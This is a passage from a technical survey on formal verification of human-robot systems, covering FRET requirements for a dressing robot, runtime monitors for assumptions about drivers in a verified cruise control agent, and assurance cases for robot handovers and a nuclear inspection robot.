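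They started from an earlier hazard analysis, which covered the errors a person could make at each stage of dressing and the ways each of the robot's functions could go wrong, for example by happening too early, too late or not at all. Taylor and others had turned the hazards into 146 requirements in ordinary English. Chakraborty and colleagues then rewrote these in FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool.

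FRET accepts sentences in a restricted form of English. Each sentence names a component and what it shall do, and can add a condition, a time limit and a probability. One requirement for the dressing robot is

```
Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped
```

FRET translates this into temporal logic, in a form that model checkers can use.

Writing requirements in this form changed how many there were. For the hazard that the user gets in the robot's way, the original advice was to track the user's position, warn the user at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop. The researchers split this into three requirements. One of them, to pause and remind the user to keep still, was identical to a requirement from another stage of dressing. Splitting and merging left 117 different requirements. About 70% of them require either that the robot respond immediately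 or that one thing happen before another.

Vague words were the main obstacle. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on robot-assisted dressing, who supplied numbers from laboratory experience.

| Original requirement | Formal version | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the robot loses track of the user | Motion stops in the same time step | Real motors take time to stop |
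| Take corrective action in a timely manner | Within 30 seconds | Another "timely" requirement became five time steps |
| Detect possible collisions with high accuracy | With a probability of at least 0.9 | The robot may miss one in ten |
| Finish only when the user is correctly dressed | Correct dressing comes before completion | A robot that never finishes also complies |

Some meanings were lost entirely. One requirement was that the robot listen for the user's voice while speaking, and another was that it stop speaking when the user speaks. Both became the same formal sentence, which only requires the robot to stop speaking once it has detected speech, so a robot that never listened would satisfy it. FRET also cannot express how words such as "valid", "accurate" and "correct" depend on each other.

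The formal versions did make it possible to search for contradictions automatically. One requirement was that the robot immediately confirm any ambiguous or risky command. Two others required it to use several kinds of input first if the spoken command was incomplete or the room was too noisy. These requirements conflict when the robot receives an ambiguous command in a noisy room. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a correction and repeated the check, but did not report the result. The tool also ran out of time on some groups of requirements, and it ignores probabilities when it looks for conflicts.

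People appear in many of these requirements, but mostly in the conditions. The user moves, speaks, changes posture or is already wearing the garment, and the robot has to respond. In every example the researchers print, the robot is what "shall" do something. This makes sense, because an engineer can program a robot but not its user. The original hazard remains, though, because the robot only has to remind the user to keep still, and the user's compliance is assumed. Only one of the 117 requirements is in the category for monitoring the team's performance, which includes people's workload.

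The researchers have not yet checked a robot against the full set. In related work from 2025, Rafiq and others monitored the dressing task as it happened and adjusted the robot's behaviour based on what they observed.

### Monitoring what people were expected to do

Most monitors check the robot. Farrell and colleagues describe one that checked whether an overhead robot in a simulated warehouse kept its distance from a human operator. A monitor can also check whether the person behaves as the model assumes, and so detect when a proof based on that model no longer applies.

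*Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with a cruise control agent similar to the one that Dennis and colleagues (2018) verified. The agent receives four beliefs, each true or false: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. If the environment model does not restrict them, the agent may receive any of 2⁴ = 16 combinations at each step.

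The researchers then added two assumptions about the driver:

- the driver never accelerates and brakes at the same time;
- the driver accelerates only when it is safe.

These leave ten combinations. If the driver is accelerating, it must be safe and the driver can't be braking, so only the belief about the speed limit can vary, which gives two. If the driver isn't accelerating, the other three beliefs can each be true or false, which gives eight.

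The property was that if the car ever believes it is safe, from that point on it always eventually believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. AJPF needed 4,906 states and about 32 minutes to verify this with no assumptions about the driver. With both assumptions, it needed 1,677 states and about eight minutes.

In this first version, the car overrides a driver who accelerates dangerously. The researchers then wrote another version in which the driver has the last word. Without the assumptions, the property is now false, because a driver who keeps accelerating can prevent the car from ever braking. With them, AJPF reported that it was true. In the researchers' traffic simulator, the following can therefore happen to a verified program:

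1. The road is clear and the driver is doing nothing. The monitor accepts this.
2. The car in front slows down, and the agent stops believing that it is safe to accelerate. The monitor accepts this too, since roads often become unsafe.
3. The driver accelerates. No step in the model allows this, so the monitor reports a violation.
4. The car may now crash, and the proof offers no protection.

When the monitor reports a violation, the system is outside the situations that AJPF checked. This may not lead to an accident, since a driver may accelerate for a moment and do no harm. But the report alone does not prevent one, so the designer has to decide what happens next, for instance whether a backup system takes over. If the violation occurs during testing, the designer has time to correct the assumption and repeat the proof.

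The environment model and the monitor have to express the same assumptions, so Ferrando and colleagues generate both from one description. However, the formula they print for the environment model seems stricter than those assumptions. It requires exactly one of two conflicting beliefs to be true, so the driver would always be either accelerating or braking. The proof would then not cover a driver who lets the car roll, but the monitor would not report a violation. This may be only a misprint, but it shows why the step from the description to the model also needs checking.

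The original notation was difficult for anyone but specialists. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, replaced it with a language close to English. The assumption about safe acceleration becomes

```
when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe
```

Other sentences state that one event must come before another, or that an action causes a belief. In one example, the car must believe the driver has accelerated before it believes it is at the speed limit. This is wrong for a car with cruise control, which can reach the limit without the driver's help. A monitor would report the mistake the first time that happened.

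Like the Mars rover's monitors, these monitors depend on the robot's sensor data. They can't detect a change in what a person knows or intends until it affects something the robot perceives. To monitor the assumption that a supervisor always knows where the operator is, an engineer would need the supervisor to record that knowledge somewhere, for example by signing for a permit.

### Verification results in an assurance case

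A regulator who has to approve a robot needs to see how the proofs and test results support the claim that it is safe enough for a particular use. An assurance case sets this out as a structured argument. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, dividing the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. The diagram shows assumptions separately so that a reviewer can challenge them.

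Suppose the main claim is that BERT2 never lets go of an object before the person is ready to take it. The handover study would support some of the smaller claims better than others.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The program keeps hold unless all three sensors are positive | 53 simulations that tested this, with no failures |
| The sensors are not all positive when the person isn't ready | None, since every volunteer was ready |
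| People behave as they do in the models | 100 handovers to ten trained and willing volunteers |

A reviewer would see at once that the second claim has no support, but could easily miss this in a table of success rates. The third claim would be weak for a factory with new staff. Webster and colleagues also cite Hawkins and others, who recommend separating the argument that a system is safe from the argument that its evidence deserves confidence. The comparison of PRISM, simulation and experiment belongs in the argument about confidence, because it gives reasons to trust or distrust the models.

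An assurance case can become outdated when the software changes or people start using the robot differently. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking each claim to the model, result or monitor that supports it. If a monitor detects a violated assumption, software marks the claim as "reopened" and attaches the record of what happened. Each claim also includes an estimate of the effort needed to reproduce its evidence, so that engineers can decide what to recheck first.

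So far, the researchers have built only the part that applies before the robot goes into service. Their software rewrites the argument automatically when a PRISM property or result changes, but engineers still have to link results from their other model checker by hand. The monitors that would reopen claims are still only planned.

One example is a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. When radiation is high, the robot ignores the operator's commands so that nobody can override its safety rules. The part of the assurance case that covers high radiation therefore doesn't have to account for the operator's orders. But at the highest radiation level, the robot stops and waits to be recovered. If somebody has to go in and fetch it, the assurance case needs a new claim about that person's safety.

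Engineers can use a verified model of a person to find out which claims about people an assurance case needs, by removing an assumption and repeating the check. The first version of the cruise control passed with no assumptions about the driver, so its assurance case needs no claim about how people drive for that property. The version that lets the driver override the system passed only on the assumption that drivers never accelerate when it is unsafe. No regulator should accept that assumption, so the designers would have to limit what the driver can do or find another way to make the car safe.
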